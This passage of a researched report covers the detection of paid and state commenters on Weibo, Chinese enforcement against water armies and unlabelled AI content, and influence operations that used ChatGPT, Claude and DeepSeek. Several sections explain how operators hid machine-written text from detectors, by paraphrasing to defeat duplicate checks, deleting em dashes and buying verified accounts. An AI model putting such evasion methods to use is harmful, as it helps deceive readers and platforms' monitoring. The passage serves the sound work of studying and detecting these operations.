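When few posts are state posts, a detector with moderate error rates makes mostly false accusations. The table applies two sets of error rates to 100,000 posts, using three estimates of how many are state posts. The estimates are 1 in 178, the published ratio for commercial sites; 1 in 380, the same ratio corrected for a mismatch; and 1 in 6, Gallagher and Miller's estimate for comments on news sites.

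| State posts | Detector | State posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 178 | Right 89% of the time on both groups | 500 | 10,938 | 4.4% |
| 1 in 178 | 73.2% recall, 2.1% false alarms | 411 | 2,088 | 16% |
| 1 in 380 | Right 89% of the time on both groups | 234 | 10,971 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 380 | 73.2% recall, 2.1% false alarms | 193 | 2,094 | 8.4% |
| 1 in 6 | Right 89% of the time on both groups | 14,833 | 9,167 | 62% |
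| 1 in 6 | 73.2% recall, 2.1% false alarms | 12,200 | 1,750 | 87% |

In the first row, the detector flags about 11,400 posts, of which about 500 are state posts. In the second row, about five in six of the posts flagged by the stricter detector are still not state posts.

Nobody has measured either detector on state commenters, so the real error rates could be better or worse than these. The 89 per cent is Jiang and colleagues' best result for commercial trolls, mostly around celebrities. It is an overall accuracy, so applying it equally to paid and sincere comments is a guess. The 73.2 and 2.1 per cent come from the 2011 test on suspected paid posters on Sohu, a test that did not use tone.

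Classifying tone more accurately would not fix the method. Suppose 1 in 178 posts comes from the state and 80 per cent of those are cheerleading, as in the leaked archive. Even if a program recognised cheerleading perfectly, at least half of its flags would be correct only if fewer than about 1 in 220 ordinary posts were cheerleading. That is very unlikely, because the category is so broad.

Requiring several flags before accusing anyone would help much more if the detector's mistakes were independent. Suppose that 1 in 178 accounts belongs to a state commenter, and that the 89 per cent detector must flag all three comments checked from an account. With independent mistakes, precision would rise from 4.4 to about 75 per cent. But an enthusiastic supporter is likely to be enthusiastic in all three comments, so the mistakes are not independent. If the detector kept making the same mistakes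 about the same people, the extra comments would add nothing.

### What tone can still do

Tone is more useful for describing a campaign than for finding its members. The contrast in mood that Gallagher and Miller found after the Tianjin explosions is informative because they had identified the state's comments by metadata rather than by tone.

Analysts can also use a sudden change in a thread's tone to decide where to look. Errors matter less here because the analyst is counting comments rather than judging individuals. Suppose a program classifies both positive and negative comments correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the true share of positive comments in a thread jumps from 40 to 90 per cent within an hour. The share the program labels positive would rise from 44 to 74 per cent. With 200 comments in that hour, chance would seldom move that share by more than about 7 points, so the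 jump would be obvious even though the program had misclassified about 40 comments.

The jump would not show that anyone was paid. A fan club might have shared the link, or the star might have apologised. Censors could also produce the same change by deleting angry comments. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would have to look at which accounts commented in that hour, how old they were and what else they had been doing.

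### The cost of a false accusation

At the error rates in the first row of the table, the detector flags about 22 sincere posts for every state post. King and colleagues cite about 100 million messages a day on Weibo in December 2012. At that volume, a detector with an 11 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 11 million posts a day.

These errors would fall most heavily on fans, patriots and grateful residents, and on sarcastic critics whose comments the program interprets literally. People would have no way of knowing that the Chrome extension had blurred their comments.

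Calling someone a paid commenter is also an insult. King and colleagues avoided the term "50 cent party" in their survey because of its negative connotations, and thought a blunter question would have brought angry denials from people who were not members. The people accused in their data included a lawyer and a marketing executive with no connection to politics. An accuser can use the label to dismiss a comment without answering it, and the accused can hardly prove that nobody gave them instructions.

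Sincere supporters of the government already suffer from the suspicion that they are paid. Han argues that the state's use of hidden commentators has backfired partly because it suppresses the voices of the regime's own supporters. A detector that flagged people for sounding supportive would make this worse, and would make the suspicion look more scientific than the evidence justifies.

King and colleagues had the names, contact details and often photographs of people in the leaked emails, which were already public. They chose not to publicise these details further because they saw no academic reason to, even though their evidence about those people was far stronger than a sentiment score. A researcher who has only tone to go on can report that a thread's mood changed at a particular hour without publishing a list of its participants.

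## How do Weibo and Chinese authorities police hired and AI-written comments?

Weibo has much better evidence about its commenters than outside researchers do, and the Chinese authorities can demand it.

### What Weibo can see

Chinese law requires platforms to verify their users' identities, usually through a phone number, so Weibo can tie an account to a registration. Weibo can also see the device, network address and exact time of every log-in and comment, because they pass through its servers. If one person in Shanxi province runs 50 accounts from three phones, a researcher sees 50 usernames with different pictures, different wording and the same province tag, while Weibo can see that the accounts share three phones.

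Researchers also lose evidence when content is deleted. Censors can remove 90 per cent of sensitive posts within a day, so Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, checked the pages of 165 government and media accounts about every five minutes. Even so, they captured only the top 20 comments under each post.

Verified registration is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people sell and steal verified accounts. In a 2026 case, police in Jinzhong, Shanxi, traced more than 9,000 linked accounts on an unnamed social platform and found that over 7,800 had passed real-name verification. According to the news report *山西晋中网安破获新型网络水军案* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the suspects had bought large numbers of such accounts for 20 to 50 yuan each.

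Other accounts are hijacked without the owner's knowledge. 检察日报's *谁在暗中操控我们的“数字身份”？* (2026), an investigation by the state prosecutors' newspaper, describes Weibo users whose accounts liked strangers' posts and followed marketing accounts without their input. When the owners undid this, new follows appeared. In a case that police in Shaoxing solved in 2018, a gang had put a program on telecom companies' servers to copy users' cookies, which keep people logged in, so it could use their accounts without a password. A hijacked account has a real owner, a verified registration and an ordinary history, so only the device or network address might look wrong, and outsiders can't see either.

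### What Weibo has announced

Besides its filter for repeated comments, Weibo looks for connections that pass through another computer (a proxy) to hide their origin, according to Jiang and colleagues. This makes it harder to run many accounts from one office.

Other measures reduce what clients get for their money. In January 2019 Weibo said it would display any repost or comment count above a million as "1 million+", which TechNode (2019) described as a move against the water army and click farms. In August 2026 Weibo said its public like counter would exclude bulk likes by automated scripts, abnormal clusters of likes within a short time, and mass likes from black-market accounts, according to IT之家's *微博：前台点赞计数器将剔除涉自动化脚本、黑灰产等异常点赞数据* (2026). The notice, as reported there, concerns only likes. Weibo can discount a like without judging whether anyone's opinion is sincere, although a fan club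 rushing to like a star's new post also produces a sudden cluster.

These announcements don't show how many accounts Weibo closes. For their 2011 data, Yu and colleagues had to count closed accounts themselves and found 4,985 among 463,231 users.

### Showing everyone's location

Weibo's most visible change was to show users' locations. It started on 17 March 2022 with people who posted about the war in Ukraine, and on 28 April it extended the display to all posts and comments. For users in China, the location shown is their province or municipality, and they can't turn it off (Free Malaysia Today, *Weibo shows user locations to combat ‘bad behaviour’*, 2022). Officials presented the policy as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference.

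Yang and Xu tested whether location tags worked by comparing comments from just before and just after Weibo introduced them. A fault in the roll-out let them recover the locations of the earlier comments. Overseas users' comments on international topics rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post, then fell back to the old level. Few people seem to have disguised their location in response, since 99.1 per cent of users' tags stayed the same.

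Domestic users did comment less, but only on local news. Comments on posts that mentioned a Chinese province fell from 8.21 to 0.42 per post, and the share of critical comments dropped. Yang and Xu attribute this mainly to people from other provinces, who had written much of the criticism and now faced replies that insulted their home region. Comments by outsiders fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, and comments by locals fell from 1.85 to 0.15.

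The two drops are almost equal in proportion, at 93 and 92 per cent, although Yang and Xu call the second smaller. The case against outsiders therefore rests on locals returning more quickly afterwards. Yang and Xu also argue that fear of the state would have silenced locals first, since they are easier to punish, but the near-equal initial drops weaken that argument.

Yang and Xu did not try to identify paid commenters, so their results do not show whether the location display deterred any. In principle, the display should make it harder for a firm in one city to have its staff pose as customers all over China. But it does not expose an official in Jiangxi who praises Jiangxi, as Zhanggong's commenters did. If officials assigned to comment kept doing so while outsiders left, the state's share of comments in these threads would have risen.

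The location tag also gives hired posters something new to fake. *Combating Disinformation or Reinforcing Cognitive Bias* reports a controlled experiment in which a poster's displayed location influenced whether Weibo users judged information to be authentic. An account or proxy in the right province may therefore be worth paying for.

### Campaigns and labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs an annual series of campaigns called Qinglang, or "clear and bright". Its 2024 work against the water army led to the closure of more than 400 websites and platforms, according to Global Times' *4.82 million illegal messages related to internet troll cleared in 2024* (2025). Some let customers order likes and reviews for themselves. The CAC also pressed platforms to improve the models that spot near-identical posts from different accounts, and to look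 for tools that combine AI writing with bulk posting. China Daily (2025) reported that the 2025 plan made AI misuse a central target and included penalties for using AI to manipulate opinion through the water army.

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. Services that generate it must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, users must declare AI content that they post, and platforms must check. These rules suit images and videos better than comments, because text pasted into Weibo's comment box carries no file metadata and a covert campaign has an incentive to leave out the visible label.

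AI comments are not banned outright, and Weibo runs its own AI commenter, CommentRobot. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2026) found that posts on which CommentRobot commented drew significantly more likes and comments. A platform that gains activity from AI comments has a reason to object only to hidden ones. Xiaohongshu, a rival platform, made that distinction in March 2026 when it prohibited using AI to impersonate real users or conduct fake interactions and threatened bans in the worst cases, according to *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* (Li, 2026).

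*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes a February 2026 announcement as the first major enforcement action disclosed under the labelling rules. The violations included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents (TechNode, 2026). In September the CAC reported on the second phase of a wider campaign against AI misuse. The state news agency 新华社 put the number of accounts penalised at more than 49,000 in *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026), and the OECD's AI-written summary, *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), adds the number of posts. In October Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced that it had acted against 507,000 accounts in about a month as part of its own crackdown on AI marketing accounts, according to IT之家's *抖音整治 AI 恶意营销号，近一月处置违规账号 50.7 万个* (2026).

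| Action | Accounts penalised | Items removed or penalised |
|---|---|---|
| CAC against the water army, 2024 | 2.39 million, including online shops | 4.82 million messages |
| CAC against unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | 13,421 | more than 543,000 |
| CAC against AI misuse, second phase, 2026 | more than 49,000 | more than 5.6 million |
| Douyin, one month, autumn 2026 | 507,000 | 1.135 million videos |

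Douyin alone penalised about ten times as many accounts in a month as the CAC reported for a national campaign, so the two must be counting different things and the rows are not comparable. Douyin also required the holders of 302,000 accounts to study its rules and take a test, which suggests it saw many offenders as careless users rather than as part of an organised campaign.

None of the figures separates comments from other posts, or hired posters from people who broke a rule on their own. They also include no error rate, so wrongly closing accounts would make a platform look more successful.

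### How police cases involve AI

Police cases show more of how the business works. In June 2026 Yuan Yue, head of camera maker Insta360's Chinese business, said that more than 1,490 accounts with similar features had posted near-identical attacks on the company within 24 hours. *6块钱一次的“网络黑水军”与被消耗的社会信任* (谢, 2026) describes how a member of the public paid 20 yuan to join the posters' chat groups. Organisers recruited in one group, supplied titles, text and video in another, and paid about 6 yuan a post in a third. They also told people with empty-looking pages to publish a couple of posts quickly so their accounts would seem real.

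This account comes from the company that was attacked. If it is right, hired posters in 2026 were still copying supplied text, much as they did in 2011, and organisers knew which account signals to disguise.

AI is much more prominent in cases where nobody hired the posters. Shanghai police caught two suspects, Liang and Guo, who ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), their AI rewriting tools could produce over 100 articles in five minutes. They published about 700,000 articles, many of them distorted stories about car and finance companies. The articles drew 80 million views and made a profit of just over 80,000 yuan.

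That is about 114 views and 0.11 yuan per article. If they had paid writers even 30 cents an article, the lower rate that Chen and colleagues recorded in 2011, they would have spent 210,000 yuan and lost money. The model made it worthwhile to post articles that earned too little to support human writers.

The three suspects in Jinzhong worked in a similar way. They registered more than 90 small businesses, used them to set up over 50 multi-channel networks (agencies that manage many accounts on a platform), and attached the purchased accounts to these networks. They then used AI to rewrite existing material into rumours about companies and events in the news. The platform shares revenue with accounts that attract readers, and the suspects' accounts brought in more than 1.6 million yuan, of which the three made over 500,000.

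Police call such groups a new kind of water army, but their income came from the platform rather than a client, and they write about whatever is popular. A detector that looks for a shared client or a shared opinion could therefore miss them.

The Jinzhong investigation began when Xiaomi, a maker of phones and cars, complained in April 2026 about a large number of negative articles. Police traced the accounts and money, examining more than 50,000 transactions, and prosecutors charged the three with violating citizens' personal information. The charge concerns the bought accounts, so prosecutors did not have to prove that AI wrote any particular article. If police released the list of 9,000 accounts, researchers would have ground truth for this kind of water army.

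The Ministry of Public Security published ten typical cases of AI-made rumours on 24 November 2026, and none involved hired or organised commenting. 新华网's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) lists all ten. In eight, people sought attention and followers, for example with a fake video of a collapsing glass bridge or a false story about a swapped university entrance exam paper. In the other two, a fan forged a performer's post and a seller used a public figure's likeness in a livestream.

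### Who would report a state commenter?

The authorities respond to companies' complaints about the water army. In January 2026 the CAC announced penalties for accounts on Weibo, Douyin and other platforms that had defamed carmakers or published unethical reviews, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published list of typical case in investigation into automotive industry*. Comments ordered by the government probably draw fewer complaints. When a county office orders comments praising its roads, no company is harmed, and the people best placed to complain work for the office.

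The authorities also have a conflict of interest. In a speech to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that CSET translated, Xi Jinping credited the same programme with strengthening "mainstream public opinion" online and containing "online chaos". Removing commercial posters and directing state commenters both serve that programme, and the same Party hierarchy carries out both. The CAC's 2026 order against malicious hype about companies, translated in Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright* (2026), is addressed to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees. Propaganda offices like Zhanggong's answer to the same Party.

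Weibo could hardly act against those offices on its own initiative. In September 2025 the CAC announced disciplinary measures against Weibo itself for promoting celebrity news and "undesirable" content, according to The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*. It also began a campaign against pessimistic and negative sentiment that explicitly covered comments. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that within a week, platforms had banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each. Such a policy gives platforms a reason to keep assigned comments like "I love China."

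Even the 2019 cap on displayed counts exempted the accounts of government bodies and media outlets. The exemption may have harmless reasons, such as showing the reach of an emergency notice. But Zhanggong's commenters commented largely on posts by government accounts, where the cap on comment counts did not apply.

None of the announcements and cases above mentions a state commenter, but they are a small part of what Weibo and the CAC have published, so Weibo may have reported removing one elsewhere. There are at least three possible explanations for the omission: Weibo may be unable to find state commenters, may find them and leave them alone, or may remove some without saying so. The published totals would look the same in each case.

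If Weibo leaves alone the commenters from offices like Zhanggong's, the least likely reason is that it can't detect them. It could see a group of accounts commenting under one district government's posts on the same afternoon, possibly from the same building. There is also a little evidence that Weibo did leave them alone, because King and colleagues could still collect posts from all 498 leaked Weibo accounts after the names had become public. These included the 202 exclusive accounts, which had almost no personal use.

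If Weibo does spare state commenters, its deletions make misleading training data. A detector trained on closed accounts labeled "paid" and surviving ones labeled "normal", an approach similar to the 2011 reposting study's, would classify state commenters as normal.

Companies outside China do publish cases that implicate states. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case study of a covert Chinese operation, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. According to OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), another AI-written summary, X (formerly Twitter) found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, about 200 of which used AI-generated content.

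American companies risk little by exposing a rival government, so the fairer comparison is with how they treat their own government. In November 2022, Meta reported removing a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the US military.

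## How have influence operations used language models?

Most of the public evidence on AI-assisted influence operations comes from companies that run language models, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which since early 2024 has published reports on the accounts it bans. These companies can see what the operators typed, including drafts they never posted and reports they wrote for their managers, while social media companies can see the accounts in an operation and what they post.

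These reports cover only operators who used an American company's model and got caught. OpenAI has no usage logs from a unit that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers.

OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In category 1, the operation stays on one platform and never spreads beyond its own activity. In category 3, it reaches several communities on several platforms, and in category 4, mainstream media pick it up.

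### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best before-and-after comparison comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until 20 September, the operators copied stories word for word from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that date, they used a language model to rewrite stories that other outlets had published the same day. The rewritten stories kept the original facts, quotations and pictures. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Other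 notes scored the importance of the source article, so the operators probably also used the model to choose stories.

After the switch, daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. Wack and colleagues chose those months as the baseline because the operators had cut back in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those would have exaggerated the rise. The mix of topics within articles also became more varied, rising from 0.29 to 0.45 on their measure. This is an increase of about 55 per cent, though they call it almost double.

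Researchers asked 880 American adults to read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that an influence operation's site published before it switched to using a language model and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, and the small difference between them was not significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both cases. The operators had therefore increased their output without an obvious loss of quality.

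The model may not explain all of the increase. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, and the war that followed would have given any news site more to publish. The site's best-known success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, also owed little to rewriting. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the large volume of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

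A network of accounts on X made a similar change one September. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, compared two posts the same account had made nine days apart. The earlier one seemed to come from a template with interchangeable words, and the later one from ChatGPT. The new wording hid the template, but the network still roughly followed a working week. In the following weeks, 56 accounts were active on each day from Monday to Thursday, 45 on Fridays and seven to nine on each weekend day. The institute thought people might be posting by hand.

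### Personas and performance reviews in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write replies in the appropriate language and to keep each account's invented personality and politics consistent. The operator also went further than DC Weekly by using Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post.

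The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the real users responded. The clients' messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that any state was involved, so this case is evidence about posting for hire.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases from about three months, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. The Chinese government probably ran four of the ten, according to the American public broadcaster KPBS (2025). In one of the four, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", the operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, and then performance reviews describing the work to their bosses. Some of the comments targeted a Taiwanese game, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the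 Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). The operation also produced an article claiming that the game had met with a backlash.

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages in Chinese that had leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The university later published them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive by Goldstein and Benson. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, they describe a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to run personas tailored to individual targets. The files include profiles of 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

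Sources disagree on how much of this was in use. The Record reports that the personas were already at work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Defense One (2025), citing the Vanderbilt researchers, also reports campaigns against both places. But Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese firms that sell such services, writes that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy had struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

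GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and denied that it answered to any government body, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The denial is hard to accept in full because a section on government relationships disappeared from the company's website after The New York Times asked for comment. Ohlberg's reading still seems the safest, because GoLaxy sells influence, like the PR company that claimed the Junpeng Jia thread in 2009, and a seller's documents tend to describe what the product is supposed to do. Neither The Record nor Ohlberg reports how many personas are in use or measures their reach.

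### Cases published in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI described four covert influence operations. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users worked from at least three countries and included someone connected to a for-hire business in Pakistan. They used ChatGPT to write articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, and then comments on those articles. They also posted comments about the case under *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s posts about music.

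The instructions for this operation required daily progress reports and 20 posts a day from each fake account, a far higher quota than Hengyang's. But the Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of category 4 because some regional news sites in Argentina published its articles.

A second operation, probably Russian, wrote about African politics under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, whose byline appeared on 53 articles. It reached the same category as the first, also through news sites that printed the articles. Its largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

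The third was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It provides the clearest evidence on what determines reach. One prompt produced seven posts in English, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six posts are a small sample, but they came from the same model and prompt, so audience size is a better explanation for the difference than the quality of the text.

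In the fourth case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", on X, on a blogging service and on the art site Pixiv. The most-viewed image they found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four. OpenAI does not think its models wrote this material.

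In another update, the user reported that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments.

The first of the two groups of accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report posed as Americans of various backgrounds and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. If so, they were state commenters because governments directed them, but like a water army, they worked for a company.

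The second group wrote short English comments and requested cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army". The user probably meant any large group of coordinated accounts, hired or not, because the vocabulary of the prompts suggested a link to the police.

OpenAI has an interest in both subjects, because it depends on data centres and related X accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT's user data had been compromised. Its findings are modest, however. It put the activity in category 1, found little or no engagement with most of the posts, and saw no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion.

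In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a think tank, and some of the researchers the think tank listed said they were not affiliated with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that used invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines.

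OpenAI put the Russian operation in category 5, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted, but the operation seems to have relied on ChatGPT less than most for what the public saw. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

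### What exposed the operations

The table lists the main clues that investigators reported and who was in a position to notice them.

| Operation | Clue | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly, 2023 | The model's notes left in articles, and the same pictures and quotations as a source story | Any reader |
| X network that changed its wording | Steady numbers of active accounts on weekdays, and few at weekends | Anyone tracking the accounts |
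| Persona service, 2025 | Patterns in the operator's conversations with Claude | The model company |
| "Sneer Review", 2025 | Prompts for comments and performance reviews | The model company |
| GoLaxy, 2025 | Internal documents | Anyone with the link |
| Comments defending Rudnev | Published text that matched generated text, and Facebook pages that showed managers in other countries | The model company, then the public |
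| "Manuel Godsin" | A tip from Meta, and an author with no trace at the university named in the biography | Meta and the model company, then the public |
| Rybar-linked posts | Posts from one prompt on six accounts | The model company, then the public |
| Campaign against Takaichi | A rare hashtag in a status report, and accounts created around the same date | The model company, then the public |
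| Data centre comments, 2026 | Prompts in Chinese for posts by supposed Americans, and an uploaded report on the group's strategy | The model company |
| Tariff comments, 2026 | New accounts with few followers that quoted the same unrelated post within hours | The model company, then the public |
| Fake research centre, 2026 | Reports to a superior | The model company |

Model companies supplied evidence in nine of the twelve cases, partly because of who publishes such reports and partly because the work would have been much harder for anyone else. OpenAI's investigators had the original text and could search the internet for copies, so they did not need a machine-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. An outsider who came across one of the six Rybar-linked posts would have had no reason to connect it with the other five.

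Some operators tried to hide the model's style. In two of the operations from February 2026, they removed em dashes, which many readers associate with ChatGPT, or asked for text without them. One article on a Ghanaian news site was garbled because the dashes had been deleted without being replaced.

The most consistent clue, as in Zhanggong, is the paperwork. In at least five of the cases above, operators used ChatGPT to write or translate reports, reviews or instructions for the people running the work. An organisation that assigns posts has to check that someone wrote them, even when it uses a language model.

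These records amount to ground truth for the accounts they cover. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had no such records for *TeleTwin*, so they had to invent AI-written campaigns to test detectors.

### What is known about state commenters inside China

There is very little evidence on whether people who comment on Weibo for government offices now use language models. The most direct evidence comes from the user behind the Takaichi reports, whose updates described what the user called "cyber special operations" by the police. According to OpenAI, these operations covered Weibo and the messaging app WeChat as well as more than 300 foreign platforms. The user claimed millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones, so by that count most of the activity was aimed at audiences inside China.

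The user also described AI as a tool for monitoring, profiling, translating, and writing content and internal documents. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

These claims come from one person's reports, which probably went to superiors and so may overstate the results. OpenAI could not confirm the use of Chinese models, but it did match several other claims to online activity, including the hashtag and a website that published personal information about dissidents. One match was on the Chinese internet, where fake obituaries for the activist Jie Lijian spread in August 2023. But none of these matches shows that a model wrote a comment on Weibo, and a team that "experimented" with a model may never have adopted it.

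The user's province had 300 operators, fewer than the district of Zhanggong had a decade earlier. The police operators therefore seem to be a smaller, specialised force, and we can learn little from their methods about the officials who post praise for local roads alongside their other duties.

The best account of those officials is Ohlberg's, which is based on company websites and procurement records. Firms sell Chinese offices software that assigns commenting tasks, distributes talking points and tracks what each person has posted. One product is called "Army Dog". Another company advertises monitoring staff, simplifying tasks and evaluating performance as its product's main features. Zhanggong's propaganda office did roughly the same work by email. Some products can write text automatically, but most systems still depend on people, and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely at the testing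 stage.

Ohlberg also argues that generated comments might spread faster abroad than at home because few Chinese operators write foreign languages well, whereas Chinese offices have plenty of staff and volunteers who can write "I love China". This is plausible, but a cheap model could still appeal to officials who find writing domestic comments tedious.

The operators behind the tariff comments also asked ChatGPT for large batches of short, colloquial comments in Chinese that favoured China or attacked dissidents, though OpenAI does not trace these to any particular platform. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts with a single office and an AI assistant. That work was surveillance rather than an influence operation.

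The lack of documented cases on Weibo is weak evidence that there are none. Weibo has little reason to publish them, and a propaganda office using a Chinese model would not appear in an American company's records.

### Measured effects on opinion

Reports on real operations count views, followers and news articles, which do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured changes in opinion among 3,160 Americans who used an AI chatbot in daily life. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from no effect on that measure. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

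Much of the difference arose because 40 per cent of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. People scrolling through a comment thread are probably closer to the covert case, because they come across the argument in passing and can ignore it. But Velez and colleagues did not test comments, and a thread can also influence readers by making an opinion look popular, which a private conversation cannot do.

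## Which signals in the text does a language model remove?

The 2011 wording test worked because paid posters copied comments to save time. A language model can write a new comment just as quickly, so copying saves an organiser almost no time. Other clues in the text come from the client's instructions, so they may remain when a model writes the comments.

### Repeated wording

Chen and colleagues counted two comments by the same user as similar if they shared more than 80 per cent of the content words in the shorter one. Suppose a client wants praise for an actress in a television drama, and each comment has ten content words.

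| | Comment | Content words shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The actress's performance in this drama was natural. Her crying scene moved my family. I recommend watching it. | |
| Light edit | The actress's performance in this drama was natural. Her crying scene moved my parents. I recommend watching it. | 9 of 10 |
| Fresh wording | My mother and I sobbed through the last episode. This actress becomes the character. Best drama of the year. | 2 of 10 |

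The light edit scores 90 per cent, so the test counts it as similar to the original, but the fresh wording scores 20 per cent although it makes much the same points. The 2011 threshold was three similar pairs from one user, so three lightly edited copies of one comment are enough to reach it. Thirty fresh wordings make 435 pairs, but possibly none would pass 80 per cent.

Very short comments are an exception, because there are few ways to say "great acting" in two words. An order to include a fixed phrase also produces repeated text, but often too little for this test to detect. Hengyang's slogan, "Liberate Thinking and Develop Hengyang", has four content words, which is only 40 per cent of a ten-word comment.

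Antonakaki and Ioannidis used invented campaigns to measure how much rewording weakens wording as a clue. They added groups of 5 to 20 fake channels to a collection of up to 195 real ones on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. A language model wrote the fake channels' posts, some pushing the campaign's claim and the rest commenting on the day's news as cover. A program that looked for identical posts detected the copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly. When each channel posted its own rewording, the program's area under the ROC curve fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, about the 0.5 expected from guessing.

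A looser program that compared words and word pairs still scored 0.86 to 0.93 on most reworded campaigns about invented organisations, whose distinctive names are hard to paraphrase. It scored 0.74 to 0.80 on vague rumours without such names. Rewording therefore removes copied sentences but leaves the names the client requires.

Language models also sometimes add a clue, such as the phrase "As an AI model...". Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in *MultiSocial*, generated hundreds of thousands of social media posts with seven models and found failures of this kind in about 1 per cent of them. At that rate, a campaign of 1,000 comments would contain about ten. An organiser can search for such remarks before posting, but the people behind DC Weekly did not remove theirs.

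### Replies that miss the point

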